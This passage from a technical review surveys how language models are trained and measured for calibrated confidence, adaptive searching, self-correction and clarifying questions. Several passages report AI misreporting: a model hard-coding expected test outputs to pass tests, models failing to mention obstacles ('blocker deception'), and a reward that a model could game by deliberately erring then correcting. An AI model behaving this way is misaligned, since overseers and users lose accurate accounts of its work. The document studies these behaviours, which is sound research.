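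*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha and colleagues, March 2026) returns to repeated sampling but measures the spread of the replies instead of counting the right ones. The measure, an entropy, is 0 when all the replies mean the same thing. For the 16 replies about the novel, it would be about 1.0 if the three names counted as completely different, and 2.8 if all 16 replies differed. A formula fitted to questions with known answers then converts the entropy into a probability of error. GRPO trains the model to state that probability for an answer it has already given, with a reward that falls as the stated probability moves away from the calculated one.

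Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.07 on the kinds of trivia question used in training, and from 0.32 to 0.03 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems it hadn't trained on. Another version, trained with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right, reached 0.16 on trivia and 0.33 on GSM8K. The two versions were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the smoother targets brought the confidence figures closer to the model's actual accuracy without improving how they ranked the answers.

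This evidence comes from one model. The method also gives every answer to a question the same target, so Adams and Baker would get identical labels. Like any measure of agreement, it does not detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time.

### Adding problems that have no answer

A simpler way to create examples of justified doubt is to make questions unanswerable. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite competition mathematics problems so that nobody could solve them, for example by deleting a necessary fact or making a condition vague. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites and judged 87% successful.

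They first trained four models with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems alone, and all four then declined to answer less often. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. This is more direct evidence against the binary reward than AbstentionBench provides, because the reasoning models compared there had learned by imitation.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. The model earned 1 point for solving a sound problem or for writing "I don't know" on a broken one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares training without and with the broken problems:

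| Model | Declined, unanswerable mathematics | Declined, unanswerable factual questions | Right, MATH-500 | Right, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

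For the three larger models, a small share of broken problems in the training data greatly changed how often they refused and reduced accuracy only slightly on most tests. The smallest model's refusals barely changed until the share reached 30%. Larger shares reduced accuracy more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

The losses on the AMC problems may come from the reward. If a problem has a chance s of being broken, and the model has a chance p of solving it when it isn't, the expected reward is s for declining and (1 − s)p for answering. When a problem is clearly sound, s is zero, so guessing has a higher expected reward than declining, just as it does under the binary reward. But if the model puts a 10% chance on a hard problem being broken and has a 5% chance of solving it otherwise, the expected reward is 0.10 for declining and 0.045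 for answering. The reward therefore teaches a model to spot flawed questions and to give up on hard ones that might be flawed, but not to admit ignorance about a sound question.

The jump on factual questions is hard to interpret. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so the models may have started declining ordinary factual questions as well. Every question also came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, so the results don't show whether the models would admit ignorance without being told to.

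### From figures to ordinary wording

Training a model to give percentages also improves its calibration in words to some extent. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model only on percentages, then asked it to express its uncertainty while answering. It wrote sentences such as "This is a tough one, so I'd say it's likely but not guaranteed". When GPT-4o converted the wording into percentages, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the model's wording before training and 0.11 for the percentages the trained model stated directly.

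Liu, Caciularu and colleagues at Yale and Google Research aimed for faithful expression in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). They estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by checking how many of the model's other replies to the same question agreed with that sentence. In the example of the novel, a reply naming Adams agrees with 7 of the other 15 and a reply naming Baker agrees with 4, so a faithful model would express more confidence in Adams, the wrong answer. To limit this problem, they added smaller rewards for correct answers and for confidence that matched correctness.

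The researchers first trained the model to give a confidence figure after every sentence, using 200 questions from each of ten tasks. The label for each figure was the level of agreement among 20 further replies. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set about obscure people and works. To select these questions, they had the model rate how well its wording matched its confidence on each candidate question, then took the 1,000 highest-rated and the 1,000 lowest-rated.

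"Metacognitive feedback" is an extra step in the reinforcement learning. After each reply, the model estimates how well its stated figures match its real confidence. If the estimate is $F_\text{pred}$ and the share of sentences that actually match to within 0.1 is $F_\text{gold}$, the accuracy of this self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_\text{pred} - F_\text{gold})^2$$

If a reply is more faithful than its group's average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of its training signal by 1 + Z, and it leaves the signal for other replies unchanged. Among the more faithful replies, training therefore favours those that the model judged accurately.

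A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then replaces the numbers with hedges to suit the reader. The table gives average faithfulness on the ten tasks, which include trivia, school science, competition mathematics and unanswerable questions. As before, 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation.

| Average faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
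| Tuning on hedged sentence templates | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning with the feedback | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With the feedback, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 when prompted to hedge. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those from the template method in at least 95% of comparisons on each of four qualities, including naturalness and helpfulness.

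The contribution of the feedback itself is less certain. Liu and colleagues report a gain of up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning, but that figure comes from Qwen, which performed worse after standard training than before it. They also note that standard training often produced gibberish. The gain for Llama was 9%. The multiplier also varies little. A self-assessment off by 30 percentage points lowers it only from 2 to 1.91, so part of the benefit may come from giving nearly double weight to the more faithful replies.

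The headline also understates the importance of the first stage, in which the model saw examples from all ten tasks before reinforcement learning on PopQA alone. Without the first stage, Qwen's average was about 0.69.

As with RLCR, a developer could put the request for figures in the system prompt and run the rewriting step on every reply. The trained model still gives figures because it is instructed to, and it has not learned to hedge by default.

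### Training for a listener

LACIE (listener-aware finetuning), an earlier approach that Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced in 2024, uses a second model as a listener to judge whether each answer sounds confident. Preference training then favours right answers that sound confident and wrong answers that sound unsure. In the example of the novel, it would favour "It was definitely Baker" over a hesitant "Baker", and "Possibly Adams?" over a firm "Adams". According to Tan and colleagues, the training also led models to abstain when unsure, although it did not explicitly target abstention.

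Li and colleagues criticise LACIE for relying on the listener's judgement, which can be wrong. When they applied it to the models in their own study, using 100,000 sampled replies, it reduced Llama's average ECE only from 0.28 to 0.24. When the models had to choose between high, medium and low confidence, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.57 to 0.51. However, the results may understate LACIE's benefit, because the models had to rate their confidence in these tests, while LACIE trains the tone of the answer itself.

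The later methods do not use a listener. ConfTuner compares stated confidence with the answer key, and metacognitive feedback compares it with the model's other replies. These checks are more objective, but they do not measure how a reader would interpret the wording. LACIE is still the closest of these methods to training default behaviour, because it rewards how an ordinary answer sounds and needs no separate confidence figure.

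### Could written principles do the same job?

Developers could also train a model on text that explains why it should be honest about doubt. A principle such as "say so when you aren't sure" is the same for every model, so a model can't use it to learn which facts it doesn't know. This training might still help a model that already has a usable internal signal of its uncertainty but isn't inclined to express it.

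None of the experiments above trained a model on such text, but Liu and colleagues did related work using instructions instead of training. A prompt that described self-awareness and asked for precise hedging raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.54 to 0.63 for Qwen, but reduced accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

A further experiment compared six system prompts, each used throughout a run of standard reinforcement learning on Llama. A plain request for the probability of being correct led to an average faithfulness of 0.63. A prompt that described awareness of one's own confidence, with a short scale of what the figures mean, led to 0.72. Explaining in detail how the reward worked led to only 0.65. The explanation given during training can therefore change how well a model learns to report doubt, at least while it remains in the prompt. Training on principles would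 have to produce the effect after the explanation is removed.

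## How can a model be trained to check before it answers?

When a model hedges or states its confidence, it leaves the checking to the user. A model that can search the web or ask the user questions could often resolve its uncertainty before it answers. Checking everything would be slow, so training has to teach a model when to check as well as how.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last train leaves. Without a lookup, the model's answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, and checking the timetable would cut that to 2%. Missing the train would delay the traveller by 90 minutes. On average, the lookup saves 0.18 × 90 = 16.2 minutes, far more than the half minute it takes.

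In general, a check is worthwhile when

$$(e_0 - e_1)\,H > c$$

where $e_0$ and $e_1$ are the chances of error without and with the check, $H$ is the harm of an error and $c$ is the cost of the check, including the delay. For the traveller, the model should look up the time whenever its own chance of error is above about 2.6%. If the same question came up in a quiz, where a wrong answer did only a minute's worth of harm, the lookup would be worthwhile only above 52%.

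The model has to estimate its own chance of error, $e_0$, so overconfidence leads to skipped checks. If it estimates 1% when the true figure is 20%, its memory will seem more reliable than the timetable, and it will answer without checking.

### Searching when memory is unreliable

A binary correctness reward leaves out the cost $c$, so it doesn't discourage a model trained with a search engine from searching unnecessarily. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained under this reward with a method called Search-R1. The model searched for every question, although it could have answered 28% of them from memory.

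Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, added two terms to the reward. A right answer earns 1 point plus a bonus that shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns nothing if the model didn't search, and a small consolation if it did. With a maximum bonus of 0.6, a limit of three searches and a consolation of 0.05 (values chosen here for illustration), the rewards would be:

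| | No search | One search | Three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even a small consolation reward for searching before a wrong answer affects training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four of them followed a search, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the consolation is 0.05 or 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model towards searching on questions it keeps getting wrong.

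The method, called IKEA, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 50.1%, compared with 45.0% for Search-R1, and cut the average number of searches per question from 1.85 to 0.91. The model averaged 0.67 searches on questions it could sometimes answer from memory and 1.14 on the rest, so it had partly learned to tell the two kinds apart.

That was the best result among the four models. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 1.05 searches on the easier questions and 1.10 on the harder ones, and the two models trained from base versions behaved similarly. These three models had mostly learned to stop after one search, which saves time but has little to do with recognizing which answers they already know.

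Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the reward for the 3B model. Without either search term, the model made 1.86 searches per question instead of 1.07, and its accuracy was about the same (48.6% against 48.4%). With only the consolation removed, searches fell to 0.89 and accuracy to 43.2%. This drop in accuracy is probably overstated, because the average includes a score of 0.21% on one test set that looks like a misprint for 21%. The other two versions scored 21% and 25% on that set. Correcting the score would raise the average to 45.8%.

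Simply penalizing each search can make a model less accurate. Lin and colleagues deducted 0.05 points per search from the score for a right answer, and Qwen2.5-3B reached 33.2% accuracy, compared with 38.1% for a version that searched almost every time. When the model skipped the search, it answered correctly from memory only 36% of the time.

The reward doesn't favor such reckless skipping. If one search would give a 60% chance of a right answer, searching earns an average reward of 0.57, so answering from memory is better only when memory is right more than 57% of the time. The model may have learned to skip too often because skipping earns more reward on easy questions and the habit then spreads to hard ones, much as refusal spread from hard questions to easy ones in Che and colleagues' experiments.

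AdaSearch teaches the model when to search in a separate stage, so it needs no penalty for searching. In the first stage, the model learns to answer both from memory and with a search engine, earning 1 point for a right answer either way. The researchers then sample several answers from memory to each question, and label the question "yes" if at least half are right and "no" otherwise. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it can answer from memory, and earns a point when its verdict matches the label.

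Qwen2.5-3B reached 36.0% accuracy with this method, compared with 35.3% when retrained with IKEA's reward. Across the models tested, AdaSearch made 34% to 38% fewer searches than Search-R1. But when Qwen answered from memory instead of searching, it was right only 45% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B only 53%. Part of the reason is the 50% cut-off, which is far too low for the traveller, who needs a lookup whenever the model's confidence is below about 97%. Raising the cut-off increased both searching and accuracy, so a developer can set it according to how much harm an error would do.

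*SAAS* (2026) keeps the penalty for searching but applies it only when the answer is fully right, so a model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. If the model can answer a question unaided, *SAAS* penalizes every search. Otherwise, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt needed. For example, if the right answers to a question took two, three and five searches, they would be penalized for zero, one and three searches. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar rule to models that search with text and images, on the grounds that a uniform penalty can suppress necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones.

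### Does a second look catch the first mistake?

A model with nothing to look up can still check its own work, but without training this can do more harm than good. *The Confidence Collision* (Phan, 2026) summarises experiments by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati in which GPT-4 criticised and revised its own answers to three kinds of reasoning problem. The revised answers were less accurate than its first attempts. Accuracy improved greatly when a program that could recognise right answers did the checking, even if it only made GPT-4 try again without explaining why. The gains came from recognising right answers reliably, which GPT-4 didn't do when it criticised its own work.

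A model can be trained to correct its own answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt each mathematics problem twice, and told it to look for errors between attempts. The reward for the second attempt included a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

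| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | Right first time | Right second time | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. Before training, the model changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones on the second attempt, compared with 2% afterwards. The share of wrong answers it corrected rose only from about 10% to 15%. These results come from Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old model. Newer models that reason at length do much of their checking before they give a first answer, and comparing two attempts can't measure that checking.

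Other methods train the checking skill directly. In *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a model solves a problem and then grades its own solution. An answer key is used to score both the solution and the grade, and both scores are used to train the model. Rewarding accurate grades is less effective when the model is already good at the task, because a model that is right 90% of the time can earn 90% of the grading points by approving everything, without catching any errors. Such training therefore needs plenty of wrong solutions, and tests of it should report how many errors the model caught.

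Checks can also become excessive. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) trains a search agent that pauses to assess its answer so far, with the reward

$$R = r_\text{final}\,\alpha^{\,n-1} + \lambda\, r_\text{assess}$$

Here $n$ is the number of assessments and α is below 1. The first assessment doesn't reduce the reward, but at α = 0.9 a right answer that took three assessments keeps only 81% of its final reward. The second term depends on how the answer changed after an assessment. It rewards answers that improved and also answers that were right and stayed right, since the model may have used the extra step to find better evidence. If it rewarded only improvement, a model could earn the reward by deliberately making a mistake and then correcting it.

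The method aims to train the model to detect what is still missing from its search without writing out assessments once training is over. If it works, the model checks as it searches, and users don't have to wait for a separate step.

### Asking the user

A model can't use search to find out what a user meant. Suppose a request has two plausible readings and the model's best guess is right 60% of the time. If the reward scores only the next reply, guessing gets 0.6 on average and asking a clarifying question gets 0 because it doesn't complete the task, so the model learns to guess.

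The comparison changes when the reward covers the whole conversation. Suppose the user's reply to a question always resolves the ambiguity, and each extra exchange lowers the reward by 0.1. Asking then gives a reward of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.6 from the guesses that are right, plus 0.4 × 0.9$s$ from the wrong ones, where $s$ is the fraction of wrong guesses that users notice and correct. The total exceeds 0.9 only when $s$ is above 83%. A model should therefore ask when the user would be unlikely to notice a misunderstanding, and can answer without asking when the user would notice it immediately.

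CollabLLM, a 2025 method from researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, trains models with a reward of this kind. For each candidate reply, another language model plays the user and continues the conversation. The method scores the resulting conversations and uses their average score as the reward for the reply. A question that would get no reward by itself can then score well if it brings the final document or program closer to the simulated user's goal.

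Across tests that included document writing, CollabLLM improved task performance by an average of 18.5% over the baselines, and language-model judges rated it 46.3% higher for interactivity. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and time spent fell by 10.4%. The time saving matters because the usual objection to clarifying questions is that they waste time.

These figures measure collaboration as a whole, which includes making suggestions and showing partial drafts, so they don't isolate the effect of asking when unsure. Another weakness is that the simulated user answers every question the model asks, while a real person may give up after two. The penalty for each exchange has to account for that impatience, and setting it too low would train a model to pester people.

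### Reporting what the model skipped or couldn't do

Some checks fail or never happen. A model working alone on a long task may find a file missing, skip a test, or guess at a figure, and the person reading its final report can't tell unless the model mentions it. Training for the task itself can discourage the model from doing so if the grader gives higher scores to reports that sound complete.

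OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to reward honesty separately from the answer. After its normal answer, the model writes a second output, called a confession, about whether it followed its instructions and where it took shortcuts. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model makes a program pass its tests by writing the expected outputs into the code, and the grader wrongly awards it 1 point. If admitting the trick cancelled that point, the model would do better to hide it. Under the confession scheme, it keeps the point and earns another for confessing. The researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the model turn itself in. They hypothesize that honesty is harder to fake than success at the task.

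*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes training GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret alone because it combines how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to admit it. It could mean that the model misbehaved in 20% of cases and failed to admit 22% of those, or that it misbehaved in only 5% and failed to admit 88%.

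A confession can include only what the model has detected, so it won't expose a false belief that the model holds with confidence. It also comes on request, after the answer, so the default answer may be as misleading as before. A developer could request a confession after every task and show it to the user or send it to a monitoring system. The method doesn't discourage shortcuts, since the model keeps the reward for taking them.

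Newer models aren't consistently better at reporting obstacles unasked. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception".

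OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce the omissions. The models can therefore report obstacles but often don't. Tests of factual questions show the same gap between the information a model has and what it reports. The instructions narrow this gap in Codex, but they don't change how the models behave in software that lacks them.

### Unpredictable outside checks

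Most of the training signals above need a known right answer or a judge that can recognise one. Disputed questions may have no answer key, and a judge may prefer the more confident reply. Phan's *The Confidence Collision* is a self-published proposal for training on such questions. It reports no experiments of its own, and Phan states that no prototype exists.

The proposal adds a stage after ordinary training in which the model works with conflicting sources, and false articles may rank highest. At unpredictable moments, the training system compares the model's reply with trusted references. Phan suggests checking perhaps 1% to 5% of replies, because outside checks are slow, and cites tax audits as a precedent. The system rewards the model for accuracy and suitable confidence when good sources agree. When they disagree, it rewards the model for noticing the disagreement and lowering its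 confidence, whichever side the model favours.

Phan describes an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which one plausible false article at the top of the search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%. The model did little further searching, and its stated confidence stayed high. Training a model only to search when unsure would not protect it against this, because it would search, read the false article and no longer be unsure.

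Rare checks may not help much. Taxpayers change their behaviour because they know that an audit is possible, as Phan acknowledges, while training changes a model only through the rewards it receives. Suppose the usual judge gives a confident false answer 0.2 points more than an honest expression of doubt. If outside checks cover 2% of replies, the penalty for a false answer that is caught must exceed 10 points before honesty earns a higher average reward. He and colleagues found that a few very large penalties can make training unstable, so relying on rare checks may also destabilise training.

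Phan mainly worries that the model will learn to look careful without weighing the evidence. It might mention conflicting sources and add cautious phrases whenever a topic resembles the disputed ones in training. Flooding the internet with false claims about a settled fact could then make the model sound doubtful about that fact too. To limit this, the proposal would count disagreement only among trustworthy sources, but it doesn't say who decides which sources are trustworthy.

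The proposed test for empty caution uses a dispute that has since been resolved. In one invented example, early studies disagree about whether the liver or the kidneys process a drug, and a later study shows that the liver breaks it down and the kidneys remove the products. A model that weighs evidence should give that answer plainly. If it still describes a controversy, it has learned to express doubt about certain topics whatever the evidence shows. The test also includes facts nobody ever disputed and questions that remain open, so a model can't pass by being confident about everything.

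## How can calibration be measured during training?

Developers can measure a model's calibration only over many answers, because a model that states 70% confidence in one answer may be well calibrated whether or not that answer is correct. During training, they have to collect those answers from a model that keeps changing.

### Many answers from a changing model

One way to estimate a model's success rate on a question is to ask it the question many times. If the true rate is 50%, an estimate from $n$ samples has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/n}$, which is 0.125 for 16 samples. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 samples. GRPO already samples a group of answers to each question, so it provides a rough estimate without extra sampling, and Ma and colleagues used this estimate in DCPO's target. For a group of eight, though, the standard error is 0.18.

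Even an exact success rate can be the wrong target for a model's stated confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model has different information before and after reasoning. If a model gets 8 of 16 attempts at a problem right, 50% is the best estimate it can give before it starts. After reasoning, it may have good reason to state 80% for some attempts and 20% for others.

Asking new questions is more useful than repeating old ones for measuring the whole model's calibration, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The test also has to be large. If a perfectly calibrated model spread its answers evenly over ten confidence groups, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.07 on average with 200 answers, and still about 0.02 with 2,000. Many tests of hard mathematics are much smaller. Ma and colleagues tracked calibration on the 2024 AIME papers using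 240 answers, eight for each of only 30 problems.

Adding answers from earlier in training enlarges the sample but can make it misleading. If the model's success rate on one type of question climbs steadily from 30% to 60%, the average over the whole run is 45%. A model that correctly states 60% at the end would look overconfident by 15 points.

### What ECE hides

In the earlier example of ten answers, stating 60% every time gave a perfect ECE but an AUROC of only 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) found a milder version of this in small Qwen2.5 models. The paper compared three sources of confidence on 842 test questions: the model's choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", a probe of its internal activity, and agreement among ten sampled answers.

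| Source of confidence | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own label | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution is one of three parts of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated in 1973:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is overall accuracy. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy within each confidence group, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so higher is better. Both averages are weighted by group size. If a model's accuracy is 0.8 in one group and 0.4 in another of equal size, its overall accuracy is 0.6. Each group's accuracy differs from that by 0.2, so the resolution is 0.04.

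The models' own labels had the lowest ECE but only half the resolution of agreement. After recalibration, the confidence from these labels never exceeded 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. It stayed near the overall success rate of 28%, which kept ECE low but gave little information about any particular answer. Agreement had the worst ECE but the best Brier score.

Rising accuracy alone can also lower expected calibration error (ECE), as in Leng and colleagues' results. Ma and colleagues therefore added positive calibration error, which counts only the groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy. During correctness-only training of Qwen3-8B, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though accuracy was improving. However, if a model is overconfident in every group, this measure equals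 ECE and also falls as accuracy rises. A model that always states 0% confidence gets a perfect score.

The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a model states 62% confidence for 50 answers and gets 25 right, then states 68% for another 50 and gets 40 right. With ten groups, all 100 answers fall in the group between 60% and 70%. Their average confidence and their accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. With twenty groups, the two sets fall into separate groups, confidence and accuracy differ by 12 points in each, and the ECE is 0.12.

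In practice, models' stated confidences are mostly a few round numbers, so ECE is sensitive to where the group boundaries fall. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, differed by up to about 13% of its value between ten and twenty groups, because most of the model's stated confidences were 90, 95 or 100. The smoothed ECE that Wu and colleagues used avoids fixed boundaries by blending each answer with others of similar confidence.

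Because of these faults, researchers report the Brier score and AUROC alongside ECE. The Brier score doesn't require grouping answers, and it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. AUROC depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence, so it can't replace a calibration measure. For example, a model that stated 11% confidence for every right answer and 10% for every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC despite being poorly calibrated.

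### Measures that don't punish honesty

ECE can give a vague forecaster a better score than one who knows the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the true probabilities of many events are scattered between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who knows them all states a different figure for each event, so every forecast forms its own group. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, at least a third away from the forecast, so the ECE is at least one third. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an ECE close to zero.

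Sorting similar forecasts into wider groups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, for ECE and the other calibration measures known at the time, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never makes the score worse, whatever the outcomes. A developer who chose between model versions by ECE alone would therefore tend to favour the less informative one.

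*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) sets out a requirement that such measures fail: a forecaster who knows the true probability should have no reason to state a different one. Meeting this requirement isn't enough, since a measure that gave everyone a score of zero would meet it. The Brier score also meets it but doesn't isolate calibration, because a forecaster who correctly gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads still scores 0.25.

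Hartline and colleagues' alternative is the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB). It splits the forecasts into two groups at a random cut-off $q$ between 0 and 1, adds up the differences between forecast and outcome in each group, and squares the two totals. For forecasts $r_t$ and outcomes $y_t$ on $T$ questions,

$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{r_t\ge q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right]$$

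where $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over all cut-offs.

In ECE, chance errors cancel within a group but not between groups, so a model that states many different probabilities accumulates more error from chance. Squaring each group's total avoids this because the variances of independent outcomes have the same sum however the answers are grouped. The expected ATB is therefore a part that depends on the forecasts, which is zero if they are honest, plus a part due to chance that no forecast can change.

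ATB removes the advantage of vagueness but barely rewards detail. In the example above, with 1,000 events, always saying 50% gives an expected ATB only about 4% higher than telling the truth does. A developer would still need the Brier score or AUROC to tell whether a model can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

### When the grader is wrong

All these measures depend on knowing which answers are right. The easiest check is to compare each answer with a list of accepted ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested exact matching on 141 answers that people had judged. It rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, or 42%, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The rejected answers used different wording, were missing from incomplete lists, or conflicted with errors in the lists.

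Exact matching made low confidence look better than it was, because every grading error marked a right answer as wrong. Feng and colleagues used exact matching to choose between the models' raw stated confidence and several adjusted versions. The chosen versions had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw confidence by exact matching, but 0.103 worse by human judgement. If a system had shown only answers with at least 80% confidence, the adjustments would have withheld 57 more right answers and only 8 more wrong ones per 100 answers. When they repeated the procedure on new questions, the difference by human judgement shrank to 0.017, which could be due to chance.

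The same bias can enter through the training reward. Suppose a grader rejects a share $m$ of right answers and accepts a share $a$ of wrong ones. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, a Brier reward is highest when the model states

$$p(1-m) + (1-p)\,a$$

When $m$ is 42% and $a$ is zero, a model that is certain of its answer does best by stating 58% confidence. If the developer then measures ECE with the same grader, it will be a perfect 0.

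Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact match, so their ECE of 0.03 measures how well the model predicted whether its answer would match the answer key. The distortion was probably much smaller than in this example, because reinforcement learning also trains a model to phrase its answers in the form the grader accepts.

A language model can grade more flexibly, but if it sees only the accepted answers, it can still mark down right answers that the list omits. In a second test, with 400 human-labelled answers, Feng and colleagues compared three such judges with their own grader, FactForm. FactForm accepts any answer that matches the list. Otherwise it consults evidence retrieved using only the question, so the answer can't influence what it finds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the three judges' average scores for right answers were 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 0.92 for FactForm. FactForm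 was no better at catching wrong answers, and gave them higher scores than the strictest judge did. Some answers were hard for people to grade as well, since two annotators who independently looked up the facts disagreed on 44 of the 400.

Grading errors also occur in mathematics. Ghosh and colleagues checked about 50 grades from a program that compares mathematical expressions and disagreed with 10% of them. In each case, the program had marked a correct answer wrong because of its formatting.

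### Agreement in place of an answer key

Most chatbot requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no answer key. Agreement among sampled replies can partly replace one. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals and found that agreement best separated right answers from wrong ones. Turning agreement into a probability still requires some questions with known answers, as in Jenane and colleagues' method.

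Training on agreement can turn a common mistake into a consistent one. For example, when asked who wrote the little-known novel by Baker, the model names Adams in eight of 16 replies and Baker in five. If training rewards the most common answer, each Adams reply earns a point and the Baker replies earn nothing. Adams becomes more common in the next round and eventually appears in every reply, so agreement reaches 100% on the wrong author.

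*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) observed such a cycle. A model trained with GRPO on its own majority answers improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly, and its majority answers had been getting less accurate before the deterioration. Leaving out the wrong majority answers kept training stable, but identifying them required the true answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so agreement is least reliable on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) found that the collapse grows with the number of training problems, so a larger training set doesn't solve the problem either.

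These experiments used agreement to train the answers. Jenane and colleagues avoided the cycle by training only the confidence figure.

Another check needs no answer key. When only one of several answers can be right, the confidence a model gives them should add up to no more than 100%. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a book and answers Adams with 60% confidence in one attempt, Baker with 50% in another and Clark with 20% in a third. The total is 130%, so the model is overconfident no matter who wrote the book. Damani and colleagues found that these totals clustered tightly around 100% on HotpotQA after RLCR. However, a model that answers Adams every time with full confidence also passes this check, even if Adams is wrong.

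### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography can contain 19 true claims and one false one, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show the reader which claim to check. If each of the 20 claims has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%, so an accurate score for the whole biography would be low.

Measuring calibration on individual claims requires splitting the answer into claims and deciding whether each one is true. Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 for this, giving it the problem, the solution and the correct final result. They used the labels only to test the trained model, but any mistake GPT-5 makes in labeling still affects the test results.

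| Steps in solutions to BeyondAIME problems | Steps right | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
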